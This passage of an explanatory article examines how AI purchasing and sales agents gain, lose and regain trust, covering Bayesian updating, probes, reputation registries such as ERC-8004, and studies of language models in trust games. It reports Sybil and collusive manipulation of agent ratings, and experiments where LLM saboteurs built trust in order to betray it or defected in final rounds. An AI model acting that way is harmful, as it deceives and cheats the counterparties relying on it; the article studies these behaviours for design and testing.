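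However, participants whom the computer left unpaid sent €1.28, barely more than the €1.13 sent by those with a selfish partner. Participants whom the computer paid sent €1.57, far less than the €2.49 sent by those whose partner had shared. Most of the gap between the two groups with human partners may therefore come from fair treatment raising trust, rather than unfair treatment lowering it. Schwerter and Zimmermann warn against this direct comparison because only the participants with human partners had learned how many people share. Their study is good evidence that one stranger's conduct affects trust in the next, but weaker evidence that distrust in particular spreads. Researchers have since measured both lasting and spreading suspicion in AI agents.

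One supplier's failure should usually lower the agent's trust in others only slightly. If 43 of the firm's 50 first orders arrived complete and the next one doesn't, the base rate falls from 86% to 84%. A larger change is justified only if the failure has a cause that other suppliers share, such as a faulty model that runs several suppliers' sales agents.

### Are bad opinions hard to change?

People can readily revise a bad opinion of someone when they keep seeing evidence. In *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (Siegel, Mathys and colleagues, 2018), participants predicted the choices of two strangers who could earn money by giving painful electric shocks to someone else. The worse stranger would inflict an extra shock for about £0.43, while the better one required £2.40. Participants were less certain of their opinion of the worse stranger and revised it faster. A learner following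 Bayes' rule would have learned equally fast about both, so the evidence did not cause the difference.

In the last experiment, with 364 participants, a stranger's conduct changed partway through. Participants revised their opinion more when a bad stranger improved than when a good one did. Bad conduct still had more influence overall, since ratings moved 22 points when conduct got worse and 11 when it got better. Siegel and colleagues note that they tested only fairly mild wrongs.

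Their finding seems to conflict with the trust games that Duncan and colleagues reviewed, where trustors who had heard something bad about a partner learned less from the partner's conduct. The results probably differ because Siegel's participants saw every choice without risking anything, whereas a trustor has to send money to find out what the trustee will do. Personal history may matter too. *A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* found that the extra uncertainty about bad strangers was much smaller in 20 people with the disorder than in 106 people without it. *Exposure to violence affects the development of moral impressions and trust behavior* found that it was also smaller in incarcerated men who had experienced more violence.

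An agent that stores its counts can already revise its trust in this sense. If a supplier has failed on both of its only two orders, three later successes raise the beta model's estimate from 0.25 to 0.57. However, the agent may not place those three orders while its estimate is so low.

### When a probe pays

The agent can get new evidence with a *probe*, a small risk taken to learn whether a distrusted counterpart has become reliable. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it has. A reliable counterpart earns the agent half the stake, an unreliable one costs it the whole stake, and later deals would have stakes of $10. The agent makes the later deals only if the probe succeeds. If the probe has a stake of *s* dollars and *n* deals follow a success, it is worth

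0.2(0.5*s* + 5*n*) − 0.8*s* = *n* − 0.7*s*

dollars on average. A probe of $1 costs 70 cents on average before counting later deals, so it pays if even one such deal follows. A probe of $10 costs $7 and needs more than seven. The table gives the number of later deals needed at other probabilities.

| Chance that the counterpart is now reliable | Later deals needed, probe of $1 | Later deals needed, probe of $10 |
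|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 38 |
| 20% | 1 | 8 |
| 40% | 1 | 3 |

Lasting suspicion can therefore be correct. If the chance is 5% and the firm will need only three more orders, even the smallest probe in the table loses money.

The agent also has to decide how often to try again. Denrell and March point out that protecting against the hot stove effect prolongs poor choices. Suppose a failed probe costs $1, a distrusted supplier has a 2% chance of reforming each month, and a reformed one would earn the agent $5 a month. If the agent probes every *m* months, it spends 1/*m* dollars a month on probes. It also takes *m*/2 months on average to notice a reform, which costs about 0.02 × 5 × *m*/2, or 0.05*m*, dollars a month in missed profit. The total cost is lowest when *m* is √20, or about four and a half months. If a failed probe costs $10, the best interval is about 14 months. An announcement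 that the supplier has new owners would justify an earlier probe.

A firm with many suppliers can learn more by sending some of its probes to suppliers picked at random from all those its agent refuses to use. If 21 of 30 random probes succeed, the agent's distrust is too broad, and the designer can correct the rule that produced it. Random probing comes close to the full feedback that worked in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment.

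### Expiry, restitution and human review

Old offences could also lose weight with time. The forgetting factor does not achieve this, because it shrinks the record only when a new dealing arrives, so the record stays the same once an agent stops dealing with a counterpart. The designer has to tie expiry to the calendar instead. Suppose an agent's prior is worth 7.2 good dealings and 0.8 bad ones, and a supplier then fails on all four orders. The estimated probability of a good dealing falls from 0.90 to 0.60. If the agent halves the weight of those failures for each year without a dealing, the estimate recovers to 0.72 after one year, above the break-even probability of 2/3.

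The supplier may not have changed at all in that year, so the right speed of expiry depends on how quickly suppliers in general improve. The record of a miscount in a warehouse that has since closed could expire soon, while that of a stolen payment should count for longer. If the prior is below the break-even probability, expiry alone cannot restore trust, and the agent also needs a probe.

Restitution lets the counterpart act first. Suppose a supplier kept a $300 payment without delivering and now offers to repay it. The agent accepts and promises to risk up to $300 on the next order. A supplier that repays $300 to steal $300 gains nothing. But if it wants to keep trading, it can earn 10% on each $300 order, and if each order has a 95% chance of being followed by another, its expected profit is $600. Unlike an apology, the offer to repay is therefore evidence about the supplier's plans.

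People might want more than equal repayment. Doheny, Roque and Lighthall (2025), in *Effects of maximum and minimum offers on reciprocity and trust perceptions*, had 123 participants play the trustee. Very low offers from a partner affected their behaviour and their view of the partner more than equivalent very high offers did. An agent can treat a repaid dollar as making up for a lost one. But restitution will not restore trust in a supplier that has no cash, or in one that shipped every seal and believes the customer miscounted. Such suppliers need a probe or a person to look into the dispute.

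A human reviewer can telephone the supplier, find out who now runs its warehouse and notice that a port strike delayed three of the orders. If there is a 20% chance that the supplier is reliable again, and ten later orders would each save $150 if it is, a review that settled the question would be worth up to $300. That could easily pay for an hour of someone's time, but a series of $10 deals would not justify the hour. The reviewer should see the deliveries and dates before the agent's verdict, since a label such as "unreliable" could discourage a fresh look. The firm should also choose which suppliers to review from those its agent refuses, because the faults of those it still uses will show up anyway.

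### Cheats that pass small tests

If every unreliable counterpart deliberately behaves well on small orders, a successful $1 probe leaves the chance of reliability at 20%. Ten-dollar deals would then be profitable only if the agent could expect more than eight of them with a reliable counterpart. Small probes still catch careless counterparts. If half of the unreliable counterparts are careless and fail the probe, a success raises the chance of reliability to 1/3, and the threshold drops from eight deals to four.

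The amount the agent risks after the test matters most. The table assumes normal deals of $10 and a patient cheat that passes every test it can recognise.

| Way back to trust | Most the agent can then lose |
|---|---|
| Probe of $1, then deals of $10 | $9.50, after the profit on the probe |
| Probe of $1, then stakes that grow only with profits | $1 |
| Expiry after a year, then deals of $10 | $10 a year |
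| Expiry after a year, then a newcomer's limit of $2, raised only by profits | $2 a year |
| Repayment of a stolen $10, then stakes of up to $10 | Nothing beyond the original loss |
| Human review, then deals of $10 | $10 if the cheat fools the reviewer |

Probes and expiry overcome the objection only if the agent also limits its stakes. If it starts at $1 and adds its profits to the stake, it can stake $10 after six honest dealings. Restitution overcomes the objection as long as the next stake is no larger than the repayment. A human review is not enough by itself, because a cheat can prepare a convincing story. The review's result should therefore decide where the stakes start and how fast they grow.

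A larger test is not always better. An order for 1,000 seals with payment on delivery shows whether the supplier can fill a large order, but it reveals little about the supplier's honesty because there is no advance payment to steal.

Giving old offenders a newcomer's limit is less lenient than it may seem, because a cheat that can easily change its name already gets that limit. Permanent exclusion therefore falls mainly on suppliers that keep their names, including honest ones that once had a bad month.

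## Deciding whose history counts and how to share it

A supplier can shed part of its record without changing its name by replacing its agent's software. Suppose a supplier's sales agent took payment for 1,000 seals it did not have and sent nothing. The supplier has since given the agent a different language model, and the agent now offers the pump manufacturer a new deal under the same name. The purchasing agent has to decide how much of the old record still applies.

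### What a record belongs to

A sales agent combines a model with written instructions, and each running copy builds up its own memory of past conversations. An operator hosts the agent, perhaps for many sellers at once, and the agent sells on behalf of a supplier. Any of these could have caused the theft.

| If the record belongs to | What the theft still predicts after the model is replaced |
|---|---|
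| The model version | How other sellers' agents will behave if they still run the old model, but not how this one will |
| The instructions | How the new model will behave, if the supplier kept the instructions and the new model follows them in the same way |
| The running copy | Little, except whether the agent still remembers the refund it owes |
| The operator | How carefully the operator tests its models, including those it runs for other sellers |
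| The supplier | Whether it will ship what customers have paid for, since its stock, finances and motives are the same |

The instructions are hard to judge because models respond to them differently. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same persona and the same memories of having resisted pressure to break rules. They tested the models on workplace decisions in 12 regulated fields, where a manager might urge them to skip a required step. Across 5,760 runs, swapping one model for another sometimes changed how often the agent obeyed the rules and sometimes made no measurable difference. The persona and memories greatly improved compliance in one model but had a negligible effect in the other two.

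All three models promised full compliance beforehand, so the purchasing agent cannot learn whether the new model is safe by asking it. A continuous conversation is also weak evidence because, according to *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), an agent can keep responding sensibly after losing its assigned persona and falling back on the model's default identity ("I'm Claude, an AI assistant").

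The purchasing agent can still estimate what the replacement is worth. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the old model caused the theft and a 40% chance that the supplier did, through its instructions or its plans. Either cause reduces the chance of good conduct to 50% for as long as it lasts, and sellers that use the new model normally behave well 90% of the time. The estimate is then

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74,

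compared with 0.50 if the supplier had kept the old model. With a break-even probability of 2/3, the replacement turns a refusal into an acceptance. Other sellers' records can improve the 60% figure. If their agents ran the old model for years without stealing, the supplier is the more likely culprit.

A dishonest supplier that knew about this calculation would replace its model after every theft. The firm can prevent that by holding the supplier responsible for the refund, whatever caused the theft. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) instead defines an agent by its stored identity, memory and code, and discusses who may authorise a successor. That definition suits someone moving an assistant to a new server, but a cheated customer needs to know who will pay the refund.

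### Why cheap names make every newcomer suspect

When cheats can drop a bad record by changing their names, honest newcomers bear much of the loss, as Friedman and Resnick show in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999). In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves for good and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can look up what each name has done.

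If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, and nobody gains by defecting. But if players can freely change names, one can defect, collect the extra point and return as a newcomer. The whole population could deter this with a grim trigger, in which everyone permanently stops cooperating after any defection, but a single mistake or vandal would then end all cooperation.

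Making newcomers pay dues is sturdier. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with probability *q*. A newcomer meets a veteran with probability 1 − α and loses 2 points to each such defection. A veteran meets a newcomer with probability α and gains 1 point from each. A veteran can therefore expect to earn *q*(2 − α) more in a round than a newcomer. A cheat gains 1 point now and loses that advantage in the next round, if it is still in the game. Cheating does not pay if

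(1 − α)(2 − α)*q* ≥ 1.

If a share α = 10% of the players leave each round, *q* has to be at least 58%. Each defection against a newcomer takes 2 points from the newcomer and gives the veteran only 1, and the average loss over all players is α/(2 − α), or about 5% of what full cooperation would earn. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population with a small but nonzero rate of mistakes. Most of the newcomers who lose points have done nothing wrong, but nobody can distinguish them from cheats with new names.

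They also point out that starting newcomers on low stakes is less efficient than making them pay, because nobody receives the profit on the deals that don't happen. By that logic, the pump manufacturer should ask an unknown supplier for a discount on a full-sized first order instead of placing a tiny one. But a discount doesn't protect the firm against a supplier that keeps the whole payment without delivering, so it would need escrow as well.

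The dues could be collected in money, as a fee for each new name, but a fee would affect rich and poor players differently. Suppose a rich player minds losing money only a hundredth as much as a poor one. With α at 0.1, the fee would have to be about 111 to cancel a rich cheat's gain of 1 point. A poor player, who can expect to earn only about 10 points in total, would stay away.

Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can get only once per market. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity and signs the identifier without seeing it, so the person stays anonymous but cannot get a second one. Players may still use ordinary names, but others will not trust those who do. For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the owner, since anyone can start another copy of a program. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) warns that reputation alone may fail to discipline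 an agent if whoever controls it can easily abandon its identity and create another. Owners could still get several identifiers by registering several companies, but that takes more effort than starting a program.

### A public registry for agents

Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly), has a registry meant to help agents judge strangers. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis drafted the standard, *ERC-8004*, in August 2025, and it went live in January 2026. The specification describes three parts.

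The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it. The owner can edit the file and transfer the identity, so a cheat could buy an identity with a good record. The file does not have to name the agent's model. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, a developer called this a big gap, because agents can behave very differently depending on the model.

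The reputation registry stores feedback. Under the specification, an agent that accepts a task signs a permission that lets its client leave a score from 0 to 100, optionally with a link to evidence such as proof of payment. The client can later revoke the score. Anyone can attach a reply, for instance to show that the seller paid a refund. The validation registry lets an agent ask an independent party to check its work. According to Ethereum, a person can still inflate an agent's score by posting under many names (a Sybil attack), and other services are expected to rate the reviewers.

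In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how the registry was used on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The version in use is looser than the specification. Anyone except an agent's owner or operator can leave feedback without permission, and the score can be almost any number. The researchers found no working validation registry on the three chains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
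|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback from unflagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

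Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded from a common source. This method could also flag unrelated, honest reviewers who got their money from the same exchange, so the true shares may be lower. It is harder to dispute that ratings are easy to inflate, because on all three blockchains one more top score would lift the median agent's average to 90. The registry's own summary is a plain average, so one extreme entry can also ruin an agent's rating. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 entries averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

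The researchers recommend using a median instead, requiring evidence of a real dealing, and limiting the influence of each funding source rather than each account. Even then, a score should not determine how much an agent pays. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that a buyer that bases a payment decision directly on a global score may risk an arbitrarily large sum. The purchasing agent could use the score to choose which suppliers to try, and the firm's own limits to set the order size.

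### Counting defections

Even if every entry in a registry were honest, agents would still need a rule for using the entries. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) propose a simple one in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*. Each player's record is the number of times they have defected. Two strangers who meet see only each other's records. They cooperate if both numbers are below a threshold *K*, and otherwise both defect. Newcomers start at zero, and noise sometimes adds a defection to the record of a player who cooperated.

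With a threshold of 1, a player gets a bad record after a single recorded defection. Clark and colleagues consider a population where players have an 80% chance of staying for another round and 2% of cooperative acts are recorded as defections. With a threshold of 1, only about 25% of these players have good records in the long run. The errors spread because the count includes defections against players with bad records, so anyone who meets such a player has to defect and gets a bad record too. With a threshold of 2, about 99% keep good records if everyone starts with a clean one, but the share recovers only to 65% if everyone starts with a bad one.

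Players who stay longer need a higher threshold. A supplier that fails by accident on 2% of orders has a 60% chance of at least two failures in 100 orders, but only a 5% chance of five or more. A threshold of five would spare most honest suppliers, but it would let a cheat steal five times before everyone refused to deal with it.

Whether selfish players would follow the rule depends on the payoffs. Let mutual cooperation be worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Let *g* be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and *l* the loss from cooperating with a defector. When players stay for a long time and errors are rare, the rule can sustain cooperation if

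*g* < *l*/(1 + *l*).

The condition comes from two temptations. A player with a clean record has room to defect once, and will do so unless good partners are common enough to make the record worth protecting. This requires the share of players with good records to be above *g*. A player one step from the threshold may cooperate with a condemned player to avoid another defection on its own record, which would leave bad players unpunished. To prevent this, the loss from cooperating with a defector has to exceed the value of a good record, so the share of players with good records must be at or below *l*/(1 + *l*).

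If *g* is 0.5 and *l* is 2.5, the rule can work, with up to 71% of players in good standing. But with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, *g* is 1 and *l* is 0.5, so *l*/(1 + *l*) is only 1/3 and no threshold works. The second temptation also affects the population with 99% good records, where selfish players would follow the rule only if *l* were above about 3.4.

Trade may be an easier case, because a firm can decline to buy from a bad supplier. If the registry does not count a refusal as a defection, the firm can avoid a cheat without harming its own record, and the second temptation disappears. But the registry would need a reliable way to distinguish a refusal from a broken agreement.

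### How language models use records

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with other ways of encouraging cooperation. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played four games with each other, among them the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. Each was told to maximise its own points. The researchers measured what share of the possible gain from full cooperation the models achieved under different rules.

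| Rules | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One round, no history | 7% |
| New partners each round; players see a partner's record and the records of its past partners | 23% |
| New partners each round; players see only a partner's record | 32% |
| Same partner each round | 59% |
| Players can let a mediator choose their moves | 70% |
| Players can agree on payments that depend on their moves | 80% |

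Records helped much less than contracts or repeated dealings with one partner. The two reputation figures have margins of 10 and 14 percentage points, so the apparent harm from the extra information may be due to chance. The payoffs may also partly explain the poor results. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, *g* and *l* are both 1, so a bare count of defections would not reliably sustain cooperation, although the models received more than a count.

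The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. Surprisingly, they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. But partners lacked a history only in the first round, so the models may simply have become more wary as the game went on. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most, cooperation rose to nearly 100% with repeated partners, mediators or contracts. They could not run this test for reputation.

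Agents can also rely too much on a record. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), five GPT-5.1 agents played 50 games of Avalon, in which a secret minority tries to sabotage the majority's missions. After each game, the agents learned who the saboteurs had been and wrote notes about each other for later games. Ellawela ranked the players by the number of favourable words about them in the notes from the first 20 games. In the remaining games, the top two went on missions 46% more often than the bottom two.

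The program assigned roles at random in every game, so a player's past loyalty could not predict whether it was now a saboteur. Notes about its style might have helped the others read its behaviour, but they were no reason to trust it from the start. One agent warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". But the comparison covers only four players, and the top two may have drawn loyal roles more often in the later games. A sales agent whose owner rewrites its instructions before every deal presents a similar problem, because its aims change under the same name.

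The saboteurs also built trust within a game by letting early missions succeed. They did so in 9 of 12 games when the agents used medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 games with low effort. The samples are small, but they suggest that agents that think longer may be better at earning trust in order to abuse it.

### When the shared record is wrong

Genuine customers can make a record misleading by withholding complaints. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay users apparently hesitated to leave negative comments for fear of receiving them in return. After one mishap, a buyer received a cheque for more than the purchase price and a request not to post a complaint. A rule that sellers must authorise their reviewers, as in the *ERC-8004* specification, keeps out strangers but lets a seller refuse customers who might complain.

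Colluders can get around a proof-of-payment requirement, because two accounts with the same owner can pay each other and lose only the fees. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, adds that collusion is harder to detect between language-model agents than between older trading programs, because language-model agents can coordinate in ordinary language. A registry that limits each owner's influence would make both tactics less effective, but only if it can identify the owners.

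Honest agents can also spread an error by repeating it. Suppose a purchasing agent is 90% sure that a supplier is honest, and that complaints are five times as likely about a dishonest supplier as about an honest one. One complaint lowers the probability of honesty to 64%, and three independent complaints would lower it to 7%. If two of the three repeat the first, the correct figure is still 64%. Each report should therefore identify the original order, so that readers count each complaint only once. Even separate reports may share an error if the customers' agents use the same model and misread delivery notes in the same way.

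Letting every agent judge each dispute for itself would avoid copied verdicts, but the agents might reach different ones. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) explain in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* that people who apply the same social norm may still disagree about who deserves help if their information is unreliable or private. Such disagreements can make cooperation break down. For example, a customer that refuses a supplier for good reason may look like a defector to agents that never saw the supplier's offence.

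A supplier with a false complaint against it needs a way to appeal. *ERC-8004* lets the supplier attach a reply, but only the reviewer can revoke the score, and an agent that reads only the average won't see the reply. A registry could let an independent third party mark entries as disputed or overturned, and leave those entries out of the average.

The purchasing agent can also limit how much the shared record counts. Suppose the registry lists 100 dealings with a supplier, only 5 of which went well, and the supplier then fills eight orders for the firm without fault. If the agent uses the registry's counts as its prior in the beta model, its estimate is 13/108, or 0.12. If it gives the shared record the weight of only four dealings, the estimate is 8.2/12, or 0.68, just above the break-even probability of 2/3. The supplier can overcome a false record this way if the firm is willing to place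 those eight orders, perhaps with the money in escrow.

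## Testing how AI agents gain, lose and regain trust

A firm can instruct its purchasing agent to give a registry's record the weight of only four dealings, but a language model may not follow that instruction once a supplier has let it down. The firm therefore has to test the agent before trusting it with real money. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) offers a direct test that measures an agent's trust by how much it pays to check its teammates' work.

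### Paying to check a teammate

In Chen's game, four agents try to leave an escape room with a four-part password. Each agent privately receives one arithmetic puzzle, whose answer is one part of the password. For the other puzzles, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. Each agent starts with four coins. In every round, it can pass, pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a full password, relying on its teammates' answers wherever it has not checked them. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape score their remaining coins, and the rest score nothing.

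Agents A, B and C run on the model under test, while D is a script that answers correctly or incorrectly on a fixed schedule. D always holds the fourth puzzle, so an agent that pays to see that puzzle is checking D. Nobody tells the others when D is wrong, so they have to infer it from two conflicting answers to the same puzzle or from the death of a teammate who volunteered.

An agent that rarely checks may trust its team or may be habitually careless. To tell these apart, Chen compared each model with a memoryless copy, which reasons normally within a game but remembers nothing from earlier ones. The ordinary version carries a running summary from game to game. The table shows how many checks A, B and C made per game in total.

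| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable D, the first four models cut their checks by about 60 to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini's drop is harder to judge because Chen reports it as statistically significant in the main results but not significant in the appendix.

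A single failure by D in the first game affected the models very differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking as often as its memoryless copy, even though D answered correctly in the next ten games. Opus and GPT-5.1 checked less than their memoryless copies, but the reduction was smaller than usual. Chen concludes that an early failure keeps trust from forming fully, but Sonnet made no more checks than when D never failed.

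### Failures close together and far apart

The total number of checks doesn't show whom an agent suspects. After D's single failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D's puzzle, compared with 7% for its memoryless copy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3% to 28%. In both Claude models the share stayed at about a quarter, so they aimed most of their checks at teammates that had never been wrong. This is partly reasonable, because a volunteer's death shows that some part of the password was wrong but not which part.

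Chen also varied the number and timing of the failures over eleven games. These are the shares of checks that the Claude models aimed at D's puzzle, leaving out the games in which D was wrong:

| D's failures | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 24% |
| Game 1 | 25% | 25% |
| Games 1 and 5 | 37% | 24% |
| Games 1 and 2 | 53% | 57% |
| Games 1, 2 and 3 | 59% | 45% |
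| Games 4 and 5 | 27% | 39% |

Two failures in a row at the start left far more suspicion than two failures four games apart. The consecutive failures also led both Claude models to focus on the culprit, so the tendency to recheck everyone may apply only when the evidence is thin. The averages for failures in games 4 and 5 look low partly because they include three games before D had failed.

A simple count of failures cannot explain the gap between the two schedules. The beta model's estimate of D's reliability, averaged over the nine games in which D was right, would be 0.58 with failures in games 1 and 2, and 0.61 with failures in games 1 and 5. An agent that expects teammates to go through bad spells has more reason to react to two failures in a row, but it should also notice when the spell ends. In games 9 to 11, after at least six correct answers in a row, Opus still aimed 55% of its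 checks at D. Chen suggests that agents condense two adjacent failures into a verdict that D is unreliable in their running summaries, while two scattered failures rarely form such a clear pattern. A designer could test this by replacing the summaries with plain counts.

The models also differed in whether early or later failures made them more suspicious. In those last three games, Opus was less suspicious of D if the failures had come in games 4 and 5 (39%) than at the start (55%), much as the students in Lount's experiment forgave a late breach more easily. GPT-5.1 was more suspicious after later failures (92%) than after early ones (82%), and so was Gemini 3.1 Pro (43% and 21%). For these two models, the later failures may have had more effect only because they were more recent.

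### The price of suspicion

GPT-5.1 earned the most under every schedule, from 3.80 coins per agent with a reliable D to 2.60 when D failed three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash always came last, with between 0.69 and 1.17. Its agents survived only 44% of the time in the games with failures, and 99% of their deaths came from random elimination because nobody had volunteered. The other 1% came from a wrong password. The order of the other models depended on how often D failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 3.79 with a reliable D but only 1.86 when D failed in games 1 and 5, while Sonnet fell from 3.08 to 2.70.

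The game's rules favour trust. Suppose an agent has all four coins, knows that everyone except D is right, and expects nobody else to volunteer. If it volunteers immediately, it keeps its four coins unless D is wrong. If it checks D first, it has three coins left and a one-in-four chance of elimination before the next round, so it can expect 0.75 × 3, or 2.25 coins. Checking is the better choice only if D is wrong more than 44% of the time. Even under the harshest schedule, D was wrong in 3 of 11 games, or 27%. In a game with no penalty for delay, Flash's caution might have helped.

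It is also unclear whether a lack of trust caused Flash's indecision, since Flash may just be reluctant to volunteer. GPT-5.4-mini formed little trust too, but it earned 3.44 coins with a reliable D, more than either Claude model, because it made few checks from the start.

Chen ran each schedule with failures ten times per model and the reliable one only five times, so the estimates of differences between models are rough. The puzzles were simple, and newer models have replaced all six that Chen tested. D followed a script in which it made mistakes but never built up trust to exploit it, and it did not react when the others checked its work. The results therefore show how these models treat an unreliable colleague, which may not be how they treat a supplier trying to exploit them.

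### Other ways to measure trust

The amount an agent sends in a trust game also reflects how much it is willing to risk. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play hundreds of these games in late 2023 and early 2024, with each chatbot taking both roles. All three sent points even when the researchers told them to be selfish. But instructions to be selfish or unselfish changed the amounts more than switching models did, and the chatbots reacted mostly at random to a partner's moves. A single transfer may therefore reflect the prompt more than any view of the partner.

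Asking an agent whether it trusts its counterpart is easier still, but the answer may mean little. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of building trust between two copies of a model, such as friendly chat or a system prompt describing a long collaboration. They then gave the model a psychological questionnaire and investment games, and had its partner try to talk it out of its answers. The three measures hardly agreed, and some were strongly negatively correlated. Of these methods, friendly chat combined with a trusting system prompt left models the easiest to persuade but the least willing to invest. Shi and colleagues found a related problem with trust ratings, which followed honesty more than cooperation.

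An agent's stated belief is still useful if a test compares it with what the agent does next. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three older open models how traits such as age and openness affect how much people send in a trust game, then had the models play people with those traits. For openness, the ranking each model predicted matched the ranking in its play. For some other traits, the two rankings were unrelated or reversed. Explaining the rules beforehand did not make the predictions match the behaviour better.

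Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, show that accurate estimates of trustworthiness do not always lead to good decisions. Five agents negotiated a series of 20 projects, each needing four votes to pass. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, the other agents updated a trust score for every participant, in some runs with Jøsang and Ismail's beta model. In the main setting, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth project. Yet having the scores did not significantly increase the number of deals for either of the two models that the researchers studied most closely.

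The researchers then gave Grok 4.1 Fast the same scores with advice on how to use them. With one hard bargainer, this raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal by 17 to 31 percentage points, but with two, the gains were at most 8 points and could be due to chance. The advice did not help reliably when the scores were all equal or random, so the gains depended on knowing whom to trust. Gemini 2.5 Flash formed the most accurate scores but benefited less from them. Under one scoring method, it also cast most of its low-trust votes against honest agents that merely bargained hard. An agent that turns down good suppliers may have a wrong estimate of them or fail to use a right one, and a test can only tell which if it records both the agent's estimates and its choices.

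Trust can also show in how an agent competes. In one of the games in Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, two agents each choose a quantity, and each earns 15 minus the total quantity on every unit. If both look only after themselves, they choose 5 and earn 25. If both hold back to 3.75, they earn about 28. Let *x* be an agent's own quantity and *y* the other's. An agent that gives the other's profit a weight θ, relative to its own, will choose its quantity so that

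θ = (15 − 2*x* − *y*)/*y*.

Choosing 4 when the other chooses 5 therefore implies a weight of 0.4. Yao and colleagues treat this weight as trust. In their experiment, it rose from 0 to 1 over five rounds. After a scripted defection, the agent retaliated with a quantity of 5, and they put its trust at zero. The agent returned to 3.75 after just one conciliatory move by the other side.

Their full model includes a second weight, for punishing unequal quantities, and a single choice is not enough to estimate both. Their published prompt for a related game also told agents to match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploits them, so a quick recovery may partly reflect the instructions. The two agents also profit at the expense of whoever is on the other side of the market, so a firm would not want its suppliers' agents to trust each other in this way.

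### Repeated games, old and new

Early studies of language models in repeated games used models that are now several generations old. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata and colleagues found that models such as GPT-4 did well in games where self-interest was enough, but less well when players had to coordinate. The models were also often unforgiving after a defection. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) describes another early study, in which Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random with varying frequency. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 tended not to defect first.

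Such findings can quickly become outdated, as Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, shows with 25 models and 38 games. In prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and the later GPT-5 Nano only 1.5%. Google's models moved the other way, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. A firm that updates its agent's model may get an agent with quite different habits. The models also differed in how they responded to a partner's last move:

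| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Cooperates in the last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 4.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round and then never in the tenth. It had been told how many rounds there would be, but not to defect. A test that stopped after nine rounds would have missed this. Llama 3.3 70B behaved more strangely, cooperating 14% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22% after its partner defected. A partner that defected would therefore have gained in that round and also made Llama more likely to cooperate in the next.

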